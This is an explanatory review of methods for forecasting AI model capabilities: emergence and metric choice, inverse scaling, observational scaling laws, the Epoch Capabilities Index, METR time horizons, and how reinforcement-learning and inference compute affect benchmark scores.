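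Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared their scores with their loss. On eight of twelve tasks, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese tests, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose, regardless of model size. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, the probability of the correct answer also stayed flat until that point, even though it is a continuous measure.

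The Brier score did improve earlier, but Du and colleagues caution that this doesn't always mean a model has become better at the task. Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-choice question. If it puts all its probability on a random option, its Brier score averages 1.5. If it gives each option 25%, its score is 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the model can improve its score by becoming less confident, even though it still doesn't know the answer.

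Chance during training also causes jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds, which determine a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do it and a group that mostly failed. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

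Researchers usually train one model per size, so they may see a jump in score where the probability of learning a skill has changed only a little. Averages over many runs can also mislead. If 30% of runs learn the skill and score 90%, while the rest score zero, the average is 27%, which no single model scores. A useful forecast would give both the probability that a run learns the skill and the score it gets if it does.

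The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error. They also found two groups on MMLU after resetting the last layer of a small model from Alibaba's open Qwen family and training 80 copies of it further. Only some copies learned to answer in the required format. Copies of a model three times as large, trained on the same data, all scored around chance or better. These experiments only imitate separate training runs, and nobody has trained a frontier model dozens of times to see how much the results vary.

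*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model during a jump in performance. It uses Pythia, an open model family with saved checkpoints from ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two checkpoints, at different times for different seeds. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters, succeeded, but some smaller models never did.

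The jump came when the model's attention heads learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint from before the jump, that checkpoint could largely do the task too. This is good evidence of a real change in the model, although the models are tiny by current standards and each main test used a single example.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. A forecaster can check whether a jump comes from the metric by rescoring the models on a continuous measure. If the small models' scores are flat on that measure too, they may give no warning of when the ability will appear.

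### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict even without a jump. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem to the probabilities models give the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-choice question a probability of 0.4. If it gives each of the other three options 0.2, it picks the right answer. If it gives one of them 0.6, it picks that one and scores zero. Even an exact forecast of the right answer's probability may therefore not be enough to predict the score.

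The researchers tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely the results on each question followed training compute. For about 90% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. That share fell to 40% when they measured the probability relative to the listed options only, and it fell further when they scored answers as right or wrong. The Brier score was hardly better than the relative probability, since it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A continuous score can therefore make a jump in performance look smooth and still be hard to predict.

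As models improve, the probability they assign to the wrong options in a multiple-choice question usually rises along with that of the correct one, perhaps because larger models learn what a plausible answer looks like. For a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these variations don't average out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change a question's score, depending on how close each option is to the correct one, so the effects have no reason to cancel. That seems right, but the overall score can still be predictable if the share of questions with a strong wrong option changes gradually as models grow, because a curve fitted to the whole test can include that effect. The two-step forecasts described earlier do this when they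 convert loss to accuracy, and several were within a few points of the actual score.

Forecasting each wrong option separately might give better predictions, but it would require fitting a trend for every option of every question. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether anyone can fit these trends well enough.

### Scores that fall as models grow

Larger models do worse on some tasks, which is called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest to find such tasks, with a top prize of $100,000. Participants had to submit a set of examples, show how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it, and explain why the task mattered.

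The contest identified eleven tasks using models trained with up to 5 × 10^23 FLOP of compute. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the same tasks on Google's PaLM models, which were trained with up to five times as much compute. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, scores fell and then rose again as the models grew, and on the last one they rose throughout. Extending the downward trends even this fairly short distance would have given wrong predictions for most of the tasks.

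Accuracy can follow a U-shape as models get larger, for example on questions containing the word "not". A small model that can't recall the facts answers at random and gets half of the two-choice questions right. A larger model may recall the facts but fail to account for the "not", so it confidently picks the wrong answer and scores below 50%. A still larger model recalls the facts and accounts for the "not", so accuracy rises again.

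Luck in training can make scores on a task fall as models get larger. Zhao and colleagues studied a counting task in which average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer training runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) points out that scores can also fall while a single model is being trained, so a later checkpoint may be worse at a task than an earlier one even though it is better at most others.

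Inverse scaling also occurs in newer models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) covers Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. On a subset of benchmark problems made up only of those where larger models did worse, small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. Because of how the subset is defined, this gap doesn't show how the models compare on the full benchmarks.

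### How many tasks follow a simple formula

To count the irregular cases, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, plotted scores against loss for the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They grouped the other 28 by whether scores fell, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or jumped.

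The 39% figure depends on a strict definition. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as irregular if an S-curve described it better than their straight line, because S-curves are hard to extrapolate from the flat part. A forecaster with data from the steep part could still predict performance on some of those tasks. The figure also comes from one set of fairly small models, so it is weak evidence of what share of today's benchmarks would fit a straight line.

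They also found that scores on a task can follow a clear trend in one study but not in another. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in the data from Gadre and colleagues but followed a clear trend in a second group's data. The two groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, the second group's data showed no trend over the narrow range of loss its models covered, but a trend appeared over a wider range.

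Even the text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. At equal loss on web text, the models trained on RedPajama looked better, but the order reversed when loss was measured on computer code.

Krajewski and colleagues predicted scores on twelve benchmarks with an average error of 2 points, a strong counterexample to the idea that benchmark scores are unpredictable. But they kept the training recipe and data fixed, chose popular benchmarks, and left out runs that scored close to chance. These choices make scores easier to predict, so scores may still be hard to predict under other conditions.

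Their data also show that no single formula suits every task. They compared their two-constant law with a more flexible one that lets the trend bend, and each was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks. The two-constant law had a lower average error, 2.0 points against 2.5. But on WebQS, a set of factual questions, its error was 1.7 points, compared with 0.3 for the flexible law.

Some irregularity may come from poorly tuned small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how loss scales in models with 4 to 268 million parameters. They varied hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how strongly each batch of data changes the model. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they couldn't find a reliable scaling law. The law was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Larger models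 were much less sensitive to the settings.

This could make small-model forecasts of benchmark scores more reliable, but the tuning experiments measured loss rather than scores. Lourie and colleagues still cite the 39% figure and say that choosing metrics carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it.

### Forecasts without a fixed formula

Lourie, Hu and Cho also worked on *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, which introduced NeuNeu, the neural network mentioned earlier. It learned from 144 training runs, covering six model sizes each trained on 24 datasets. NeuNeu uses a model's scores and token probabilities from the first 20% of a training run to predict the scores for the rest. Because its training data included many kinds of curves, it can predict a plateau or a decline as well as a rise.

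Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for logistic laws. Those tasks are less varied than they sound, since 57 of them are individual MMLU subjects. But the advantage doesn't depend on MMLU, because the average errors on the other nine benchmarks were 1.8 and 3.6 points. The size of the improvement varies a lot by task. The error fell from 4.0 points to 0.5 on HellaSwag, but only from 6.5 to 5.3 on BoolQ.

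The logistic laws had an advantage in this comparison because they used the model's true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. But they were also at a disadvantage because they lacked the model's earlier scores on the task. A version of the network given only those scores achieved about 90% of the improvement, so much of the gain may come from having this particular model's past results. The token probabilities added the rest.

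The network also predicts a range for each score. Its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the actual results, so they were only slightly too narrow. It correctly predicted which of two training runs would end with the higher score on a task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws. It also outperformed those laws on 13 tasks excluded from its training, and on models with up to 12 billion parameters, over ten times larger than any in its training data.

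NeuNeu can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but it can't forecast a model's scores before training starts, because it needs the first fifth of the run. The researchers have tested it only on classification tasks, in which a model chooses among given answers. They expect that tasks in which the model writes its own answer may scale differently.

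## Predicting one capability from others

A model's scores on published tests help predict how it will do on tests it hasn't taken yet, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Outsiders can look up these scores, though they usually can't follow the model's training run. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, cites an analysis by Ilić in which a single factor explained 85% of the variation in scores on two public leaderboards.

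Some of this overlap exists because nearly all the tests require a model to understand a question and keep track of several facts. Most of it probably comes from developers using more training compute and better training text, which raise scores on almost every test at once.

If two benchmark scores share a cause, one can predict the other even if no single ability underlies both. For example, children's feet and vocabularies both grow with age, so a child's shoe size predicts their vocabulary fairly well. That prediction fails for a child with unusual schooling, and a score forecast can similarly fail for a model trained heavily on mathematics.

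A researcher can forecast a new model's score on a target test without training any models. They collect existing models' scores on both the familiar tests and the target test, fit a curve that predicts the target score from the others, and apply it to the new model's scores on the familiar tests.

### Observational scaling laws

In 2024, Ruan and colleagues built "observational scaling laws" from about 100 public models in many families. A family is a set of models that one developer trains in different sizes by the same recipe, such as Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers pooled families because most have only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable curve.

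They started with a table of scores for 77 base models, which have only been through pretraining, on eight benchmarks. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most from model to model. Apart from a constant, it was

PC-1 = 0.55 × GSM8K + 0.45 × MMLU + 0.38 × HellaSwag + 0.35 × HumanEval + 0.34 × ARC-Challenge + smaller terms

All eight weights are positive, so PC-1 works like an average score, and it accounts for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Further weighted sums capture variation that PC-1 misses. PC-2 has positive weights on math and programming and a large negative one on HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test, so it is high for models that are strong at math and code relative to their everyday language. PC-3 mostly reflects programming. Together the three components account for about 97% of the variation, but a high share is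 easier to reach with only eight tests, several of them similar.

Within each family, the components rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. For Llama-2, with C in units of 10^21 FLOP, the line is

PC-1 = 0.52 × log10 C − 0.92

For Falcon, another open family, the slope is 0.29 and the constant is −0.44. A Falcon model trained with 10^24 FLOP therefore has a PC-1 of 0.43, which a Llama-2 model would reach with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Ruan and colleagues use this conversion to express every model's capability as the compute a Llama-2 model would need to match it.

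The lines fit closely in all twelve plotted families, with R² values of 0.94 or more (1 is a perfect fit). This is weak evidence for some families, such as Llama-2, which has only three models. A straight line nearly always fits three steadily rising points well.

The last step is a logistic curve from the components to the target task:

target score = h × σ(b0 + b1 × PC-1 + b2 × PC-2 + b3 × PC-3)

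Here h is a ceiling between 0.8 and 1, and the b values are fitted constants. All families share this curve. The method assumes that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, and that two models with the same components will get the same score on the target task whoever trained them.

Because the last formula doesn't use compute, Ruan and colleagues could predict GPT-4's performance on two collections of agent tasks, which require a series of actions, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. On tasks known for sudden jumps in performance, they had models from enough families to fill the gaps between sizes, and the jumps turned out to be steep S-curves. Models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 were enough to predict how stronger ones would score on these tasks. They estimate that this kind of forecast needs only 10 to 20 well-chosen models.

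Forecasters can first predict the capability measure from a model's release date, which lets them make forecasts for models that don't exist yet.

### Several skills instead of one

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, criticize the 2024 method for fitting separate coefficients to every family, which they say leads to poor fits and weak predictions. In their version, each model has several skills, and each skill follows the same rule:

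skill = family effect + common effect of parameters and training tokens

The family effect captures everything about a developer's recipe that outsiders can't observe. A benchmark score then depends on a weighted sum of the skills:

expected score = floor + (1 − floor) × σ(weighted skills + constant)

Actual scores scatter around the expected score, and the framework estimates the amount of scatter for each benchmark. To calculate a prediction interval, the researchers draw plausible values for the fitted constants and the family effect, then draw a score from the resulting distribution. They repeat this many times and take the range that contains, say, the middle 90% of the drawn scores. Someone who has tested only the small models in a family can use this method to get a range of likely scores for a larger one.

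The data covered 285 open models and 12 benchmarks. Cai and colleagues tried up to twelve skills and settled on four, because adding more barely improved the fit once they penalized the extra constants. They tied each skill to one test that depends on no other skill: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following precise instructions, HellaSwag for common sense, and BIG-Bench Hard for logic and language puzzles. Without these ties, many different sets of skills would fit the scores equally well. The other tests mostly depended on the skills one would expect. For example, GSM8K depended strongly on the mathematics skill.

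The two methods differ on whether model families gain from compute at the same rate. Ruan and colleagues found slopes from 0.13 for OPT, an early open family from Meta, to 0.58 for CodeLlama. Cai and colleagues assume that parameters and tokens have the same effect in every family and that families differ only in their starting level. Part of the disagreement may come from how each method measures skill. OPT models are weak, and weak models are on the flat part of the S-curve, where a real gain in skill hardly changes the score. PC-1 is a sum of raw scores, so its slope is low there, while a model of underlying skill can correct for this.

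Using a common slope for all families also makes sense when data is scarce. The 285 models belong to 170 families, partly because Cai and colleagues count a base model and its fine-tuned version as separate families. That averages fewer than two models per family, too few to fit a separate slope for each, since a slope needs at least two points. The drawback is that a family that gains faster than the rest will score above its forecasts as its models scale up.

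### The score a budget can buy

Most scaling curves have about as many models above them as below. A developer planning a model may care more about what a good team can achieve with a given amount of compute. Many public models fall short of that because their developers used poor data or did little post-training.

*Prescriptive Scaling*, from February 2026, estimates this upper boundary by using quantile regression to fit an S-curve in the logarithm of pretraining compute to a high percentile of the scores. An ordinary fit penalizes errors above and below the curve equally. To estimate the 95th percentile, for example, quantile regression penalizes a score above the curve 19 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 5% of scores are above it.

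The researchers fitted the boundaries to older models and checked them against newer ones. On most tasks the boundary hardly moved, so newer models did better mainly because they used more compute or came closer to the existing boundary. The exception was mathematical reasoning, where the boundary kept rising, so a developer who relied on the old one would have underestimated what the same compute could achieve later. The boundary also depends on a fairly small number of top models, so a few trained on the test questions could raise it.

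### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table of scores, and Ruan and colleagues had to fill in less than 1% of theirs. Tables that cover several years are mostly empty. The first version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) used 1,123 scores for 147 models and 39 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

The index uses item response theory, a method for comparing students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

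score = σ(a_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m (its ECI). D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals that difficulty should score 50%. The slope a_b determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The fit uses only benchmark scores, so release dates and compute don't affect a model's ECI.

Two benchmarks can have the same difficulty but very different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope a_b is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. For a model's score to rise from 20% to 80%, its capability must increase by 2.77/a_b, which is about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. A benchmark with a gentle slope is useful over a wider range of models, but it separates models of similar capability less sharply.

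Overlapping benchmarks make it possible to compare models from different years. For example, Epoch AI has a GSM8K score but no mock AIME score for LLaMA-7B, a small model from February 2023, and a mock AIME score but no GSM8K score for GPT-5, from August 2025. GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on the mock AIME, which helps show how much harder the mock AIME is. With enough such links, the fit can place LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 on one scale, at 96 and 150 in the 2025 version.

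Doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope would leave the formula's predicted scores unchanged, and so would adding 100 to every capability and difficulty. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. That places it 1.2 times as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

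### An example with two benchmarks

Suppose there are only two tests, one easy and one hard. Two models, P and Q, have taken both. An older model has taken only the easy test, and a newer one has taken only the hard test. All the scores are invented.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 5% | 130 (fixed) |
| Q | 95% | 50% | 150 (fixed) |
| Older model | 27% | – | 110 |
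| Newer model | – | 82% | 160 |

The formula becomes a straight line if each score s is converted to its log odds:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a_b × (C_m − D_b)

On the easy test, the log odds are about 1 for P and about 3 for Q, a rise of 2 over 20 ECI points, so the slope is 0.1. The log odds reach zero at an ECI 10 points below P's, so the difficulty is 120. On the hard test, the log odds are about −3 for P and about 0 for Q, so the slope is 0.15 and the difficulty is 150.

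The older model's 27% on the easy test corresponds to log odds of −1, which places the model at 110, ten points below the test's difficulty. The newer model's 82% on the hard test corresponds to log odds of 1.5, which places it at 160, ten points above that test's difficulty. The models are therefore 50 points apart on the scale, even though they have no test in common. Based on these positions, the newer model should score σ(0.1 × 40), or 98%, on the easy test, and the older one should score 0.2% on the hard test.

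Both P and Q need to have taken the two tests. If only P had, its scores would fit any combination of slope and difficulty that gave the right log odds at 130, and nobody could tell how far apart the other two models are.

Scores near a benchmark's ceiling are an imprecise measure of capability. If the newer model had taken only the easy test, a score of 98% would put it at 159 and a score of 99% at 166. A one-point difference near 50% would change the estimate by only 0.4 points. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows the same effect with a toy model of real benchmarks, in which a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4.

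### Fitting the index to real scores

Real scores don't fit the formula exactly, so Epoch AI needs more than two linking models and has to decide how to weigh conflicting results. It used to choose the values that minimized the squared errors. In November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian model. Álvarez and Barry (2026) say in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

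The Bayesian fit produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. A model's published ECI is the average of its range, and the interval around it should contain the true value with 90% probability. Each benchmark has its own noise level, and results on noisier benchmarks count for less. The expected noise is greatest for scores near 50% and shrinks toward 0% and 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their values are fixed, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

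To get an ECI, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after correction for guessing. Once it qualifies, its scores outside that range count too. The log odds of a 100% score are infinite, so Epoch AI changes it to 99.9%. This choice is somewhat arbitrary, and Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that it affects the results. In the invented example, a perfect score on the easy test would mean an ECI of 189 with a cutoff of 99.9%, but 166 with a cutoff of 99%. Real models have other scores that reduce this effect.

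Some of the input scores come from developers, who may publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and by using independent leaderboards, which report scores however they turn out. It can't correct for developers who train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and it has some evidence that makers of open models do this more.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this depends on the formula, and a different S-curve could fit the scores about as well while stretching some parts of the scale relative to others. The order of the models is therefore more reliable than the distances between them, particularly for models far apart in time.

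### Models with uneven abilities

A single number can't show that a model is much better at some things than at others. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had an ECI of 136.2, and a version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek had trained to reason had 136.4. On the mock AIME, the Claude model scored 22% and the Llama model 51%. A prediction based on ECI alone would have given both models nearly the same score.

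To measure such differences, Epoch AI calculates separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. It keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks from one field (*Domain-specific ECI*). A model with a math index of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on math as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but worse on other tests.

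Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows Anthropic's Claude models above their general ECI on software in most generations and below it on math. The math gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general level. The comparisons are relative to other AI models, so a low math index doesn't mean that Claude is worse at math than at software in absolute terms.

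The differences can reverse a ranking. Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compare the two leading models of September 2026:

| Model | General ECI | Software index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra's math index was 170, four points above its general ECI. On a benchmark where Astra scores around 50%, a four-point gap changes the expected score by about 8 percentage points if the slope is as gentle as WeirdML's and by about 20 if it is as steep as ARC-AGI's. Forecasters predicting a math score should therefore use other math scores where possible.

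Epoch AI rescales each field index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the indices can't show whether AI is improving faster at math than at software. They can show only differences between models or a sudden jump by one of them.

### From the ECI to hours of human work

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to complete it, at which the model is predicted to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates it by having models attempt software and reasoning tasks that it has timed people on. This takes a while. When Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex almost simultaneously in February 2026, one forecaster tried to predict METR's results from the models' other scores.

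The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the ECI because the latest models had few scores on the old ones. They were SWE-bench Pro (software), ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles), GDPval-AA (professional work) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks). The new fit used ten benchmarks, all of them agentic or hard reasoning tests. The forecaster then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against capability, using eight models from 2025 that METR had already measured. The most capable model got twice the weight of the least capable one, assuming that new models resemble recent ones more.

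The line matched the known results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 very well. But the two new models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6, had only one benchmark in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where they scored 65% and 63% respectively. Opus 4.6 got a much longer predicted time horizon because it also had an extremely high score on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest benchmark according to the fit, for which GPT-5.3-Codex had no score.

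The forecaster didn't believe the gap was real, because each company had probably published the results that made its model look best, and because Anthropic's earlier models had tended to score slightly below the line while several of OpenAI's had scored above it. The forecaster's final guesses were 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. A poll of the forecaster's Twitter followers gave averages of 7.9 and 8.7 hours, respectively.

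Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, including a very high one on ARC-AGI-2. The new data lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-bench Pro. The ECI formula calculates a model's capability as the benchmark's difficulty plus an amount that depends on the model's score, so Opus 4.6's estimate fell even though its results hadn't changed, and GPT-5.3-Codex's rose slightly above it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest prediction, at 11 hours, but its predecessor had fallen 18.5% short of its own prediction. A similar shortfall would reduce the 11 hours to 9.

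A small error in a model's capability score can change this kind of forecast a lot. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, an error of 3 points changes a model's predicted time horizon by a factor of 1.5, for example from 8 hours to 12.

METR first estimated time horizons of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. The original fit had correctly put Opus 4.6 well ahead. The forecaster's correction for selective reporting made that prediction worse, and adding data from Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed the predicted order of the two models. The size of the prediction error for Opus 4.6 is uncertain because METR's 95% interval ran from 6 to 98 hours.

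## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on each answer

Forecasts based on training compute leave out reinforcement learning (RL) and inference compute, which both raise a model's scores after pretraining. RL trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. Inference compute allows longer reasoning, repeated attempts or longer agent runs. Models with the same pretraining compute can therefore score very differently, as can a single model with different inference budgets.

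### Learning from answers that can be checked

In this kind of training, the model makes several attempts at a problem, say 16, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 get the same mark, the model learns nothing from that problem.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits this logistic curve to the pass rate R at RL compute C:

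R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the model has achieved half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. With B = 2, close to the value for the study's best recipe, the model has achieved 80% of the possible gain at twice Cmid and 94% at four times Cmid.

The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip). The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely. This extrapolation was short, about a fifth as long as the fitted range on a logarithmic scale.

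Training recipes differ in both how fast scores improve and the ceiling they approach. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the 0.02 margin the researchers estimated from three repeated runs. Allowing longer reasoning during training slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a developer who compares recipes only in short runs may pick one with a lower ceiling.

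*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the logistic curve with a straight line in log compute and finds that both fit with an average R² above 0.99. Scores level off only late in training, at budgets most developers never reach. Predictions for math were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but those for coding and planning were more erratic.

An accurate RL curve also may not predict benchmark scores. The 8-billion-parameter model's pass rate was measured on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection it trained on. In runs that used fewer problems per training step, benchmark scores stalled while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising.

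### Repeated attempts

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5%, this is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50.

The formula applies to a single task, so using a benchmark's average score for p gives the wrong answer. Suppose a model scores 5% on a benchmark because it has a 10% chance of solving each of half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Using 5% for p, the formula predicts that the model will solve 92% of the tasks within 50 attempts. It will actually solve about 50%, and further attempts will add almost nothing.

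*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured the share of problems a model solves at least once over repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, an open DeepSeek model went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt score at the time was 43%. The problems must have varied a lot in difficulty, because a model with a 15.9% chance on every problem would have solved practically all of them within 250 attempts. Across several tasks and models, the share solved often rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

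These gains are useful only if something can recognize the right answer. Tests can do this for software, and proof checkers can for formal mathematics. The 56% figure relies on the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer with a new bug may not have tests that good.

Where no checker exists, the simplest substitute is majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer. This reduces random mistakes but makes consistent ones more likely. For example, if a model picks the right one of two possible answers 60% of the time, a majority of 5 votes is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 votes is right 98% of the time. If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 votes is right just 2% of the time.

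OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with RL to reason at length before answering. On AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. On GPQA Diamond, voting raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and the score on the biology questions fell from 69.2% to 68.4%.

A version of o1 trained further on programming scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 programs per problem. Choosing those 50 at random from its candidates would have earned 156 points on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, and needed no method for choosing among its programs because the contest's grader identified the best ones.

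### The o1 and o3 curves

OpenAI announced o1 with two plots of its single-attempt accuracy on AIME, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale in both. Accuracy rose along a roughly straight line in each, but OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord estimates that each compute axis covers about a hundredfold increase. He reads accuracy as rising from about 20% to 80% with inference compute and from about 33% to 66% with RL compute.

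A straight line on a logarithmic axis can make progress seem to require less compute than it does, as Ord also argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*. If a hundredfold increase in compute raises a score by 60 points, each 10-point gain requires more than doubling the compute. Going from 70% to 80% then takes more additional compute than the total used to reach 70%.

In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, test a preview of its next reasoning model, o3, at two budgets. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results for 100 private tasks from ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test:

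| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

The larger budget took about 172 times as much compute and halved the share of unsolved tasks. Dividing tokens by samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample at both budgets, so all the extra compute went into more samples rather than longer ones. This may be why performance improved so much less with added compute than in the o1 plot, although the two tests also differ.

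Paying a person to solve the puzzles costs about $5 per task. The o3 preview had trained on 75% of the public training puzzles, and OpenAI released a different model as o3 in April 2025. The released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize lists a score of 60.8% at the high setting, at a cost of $0.50 per task.

Dollar costs depend on the price list as well as the model. ARC Prize put the smaller o3 run at $200 per task in mid-2025 and later at $26, because it had switched to another OpenAI model's prices. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* records the first published cost for the 400 public tasks as $6,677, but ARC Prize's table now lists $66,772 for the same score. Tokens are a safer unit for comparing runs of one model, but they can mislead in comparisons between models because a token from a large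 model takes more compute.

### Agents on larger budgets

An agent works on a task in many steps, such as running code, reading the result and trying again. Testers usually stop it after a set number of tokens or steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that such limits had started to hide a lot of what new models can do.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, covers tests run with the security company Irregular. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the extra tokens.

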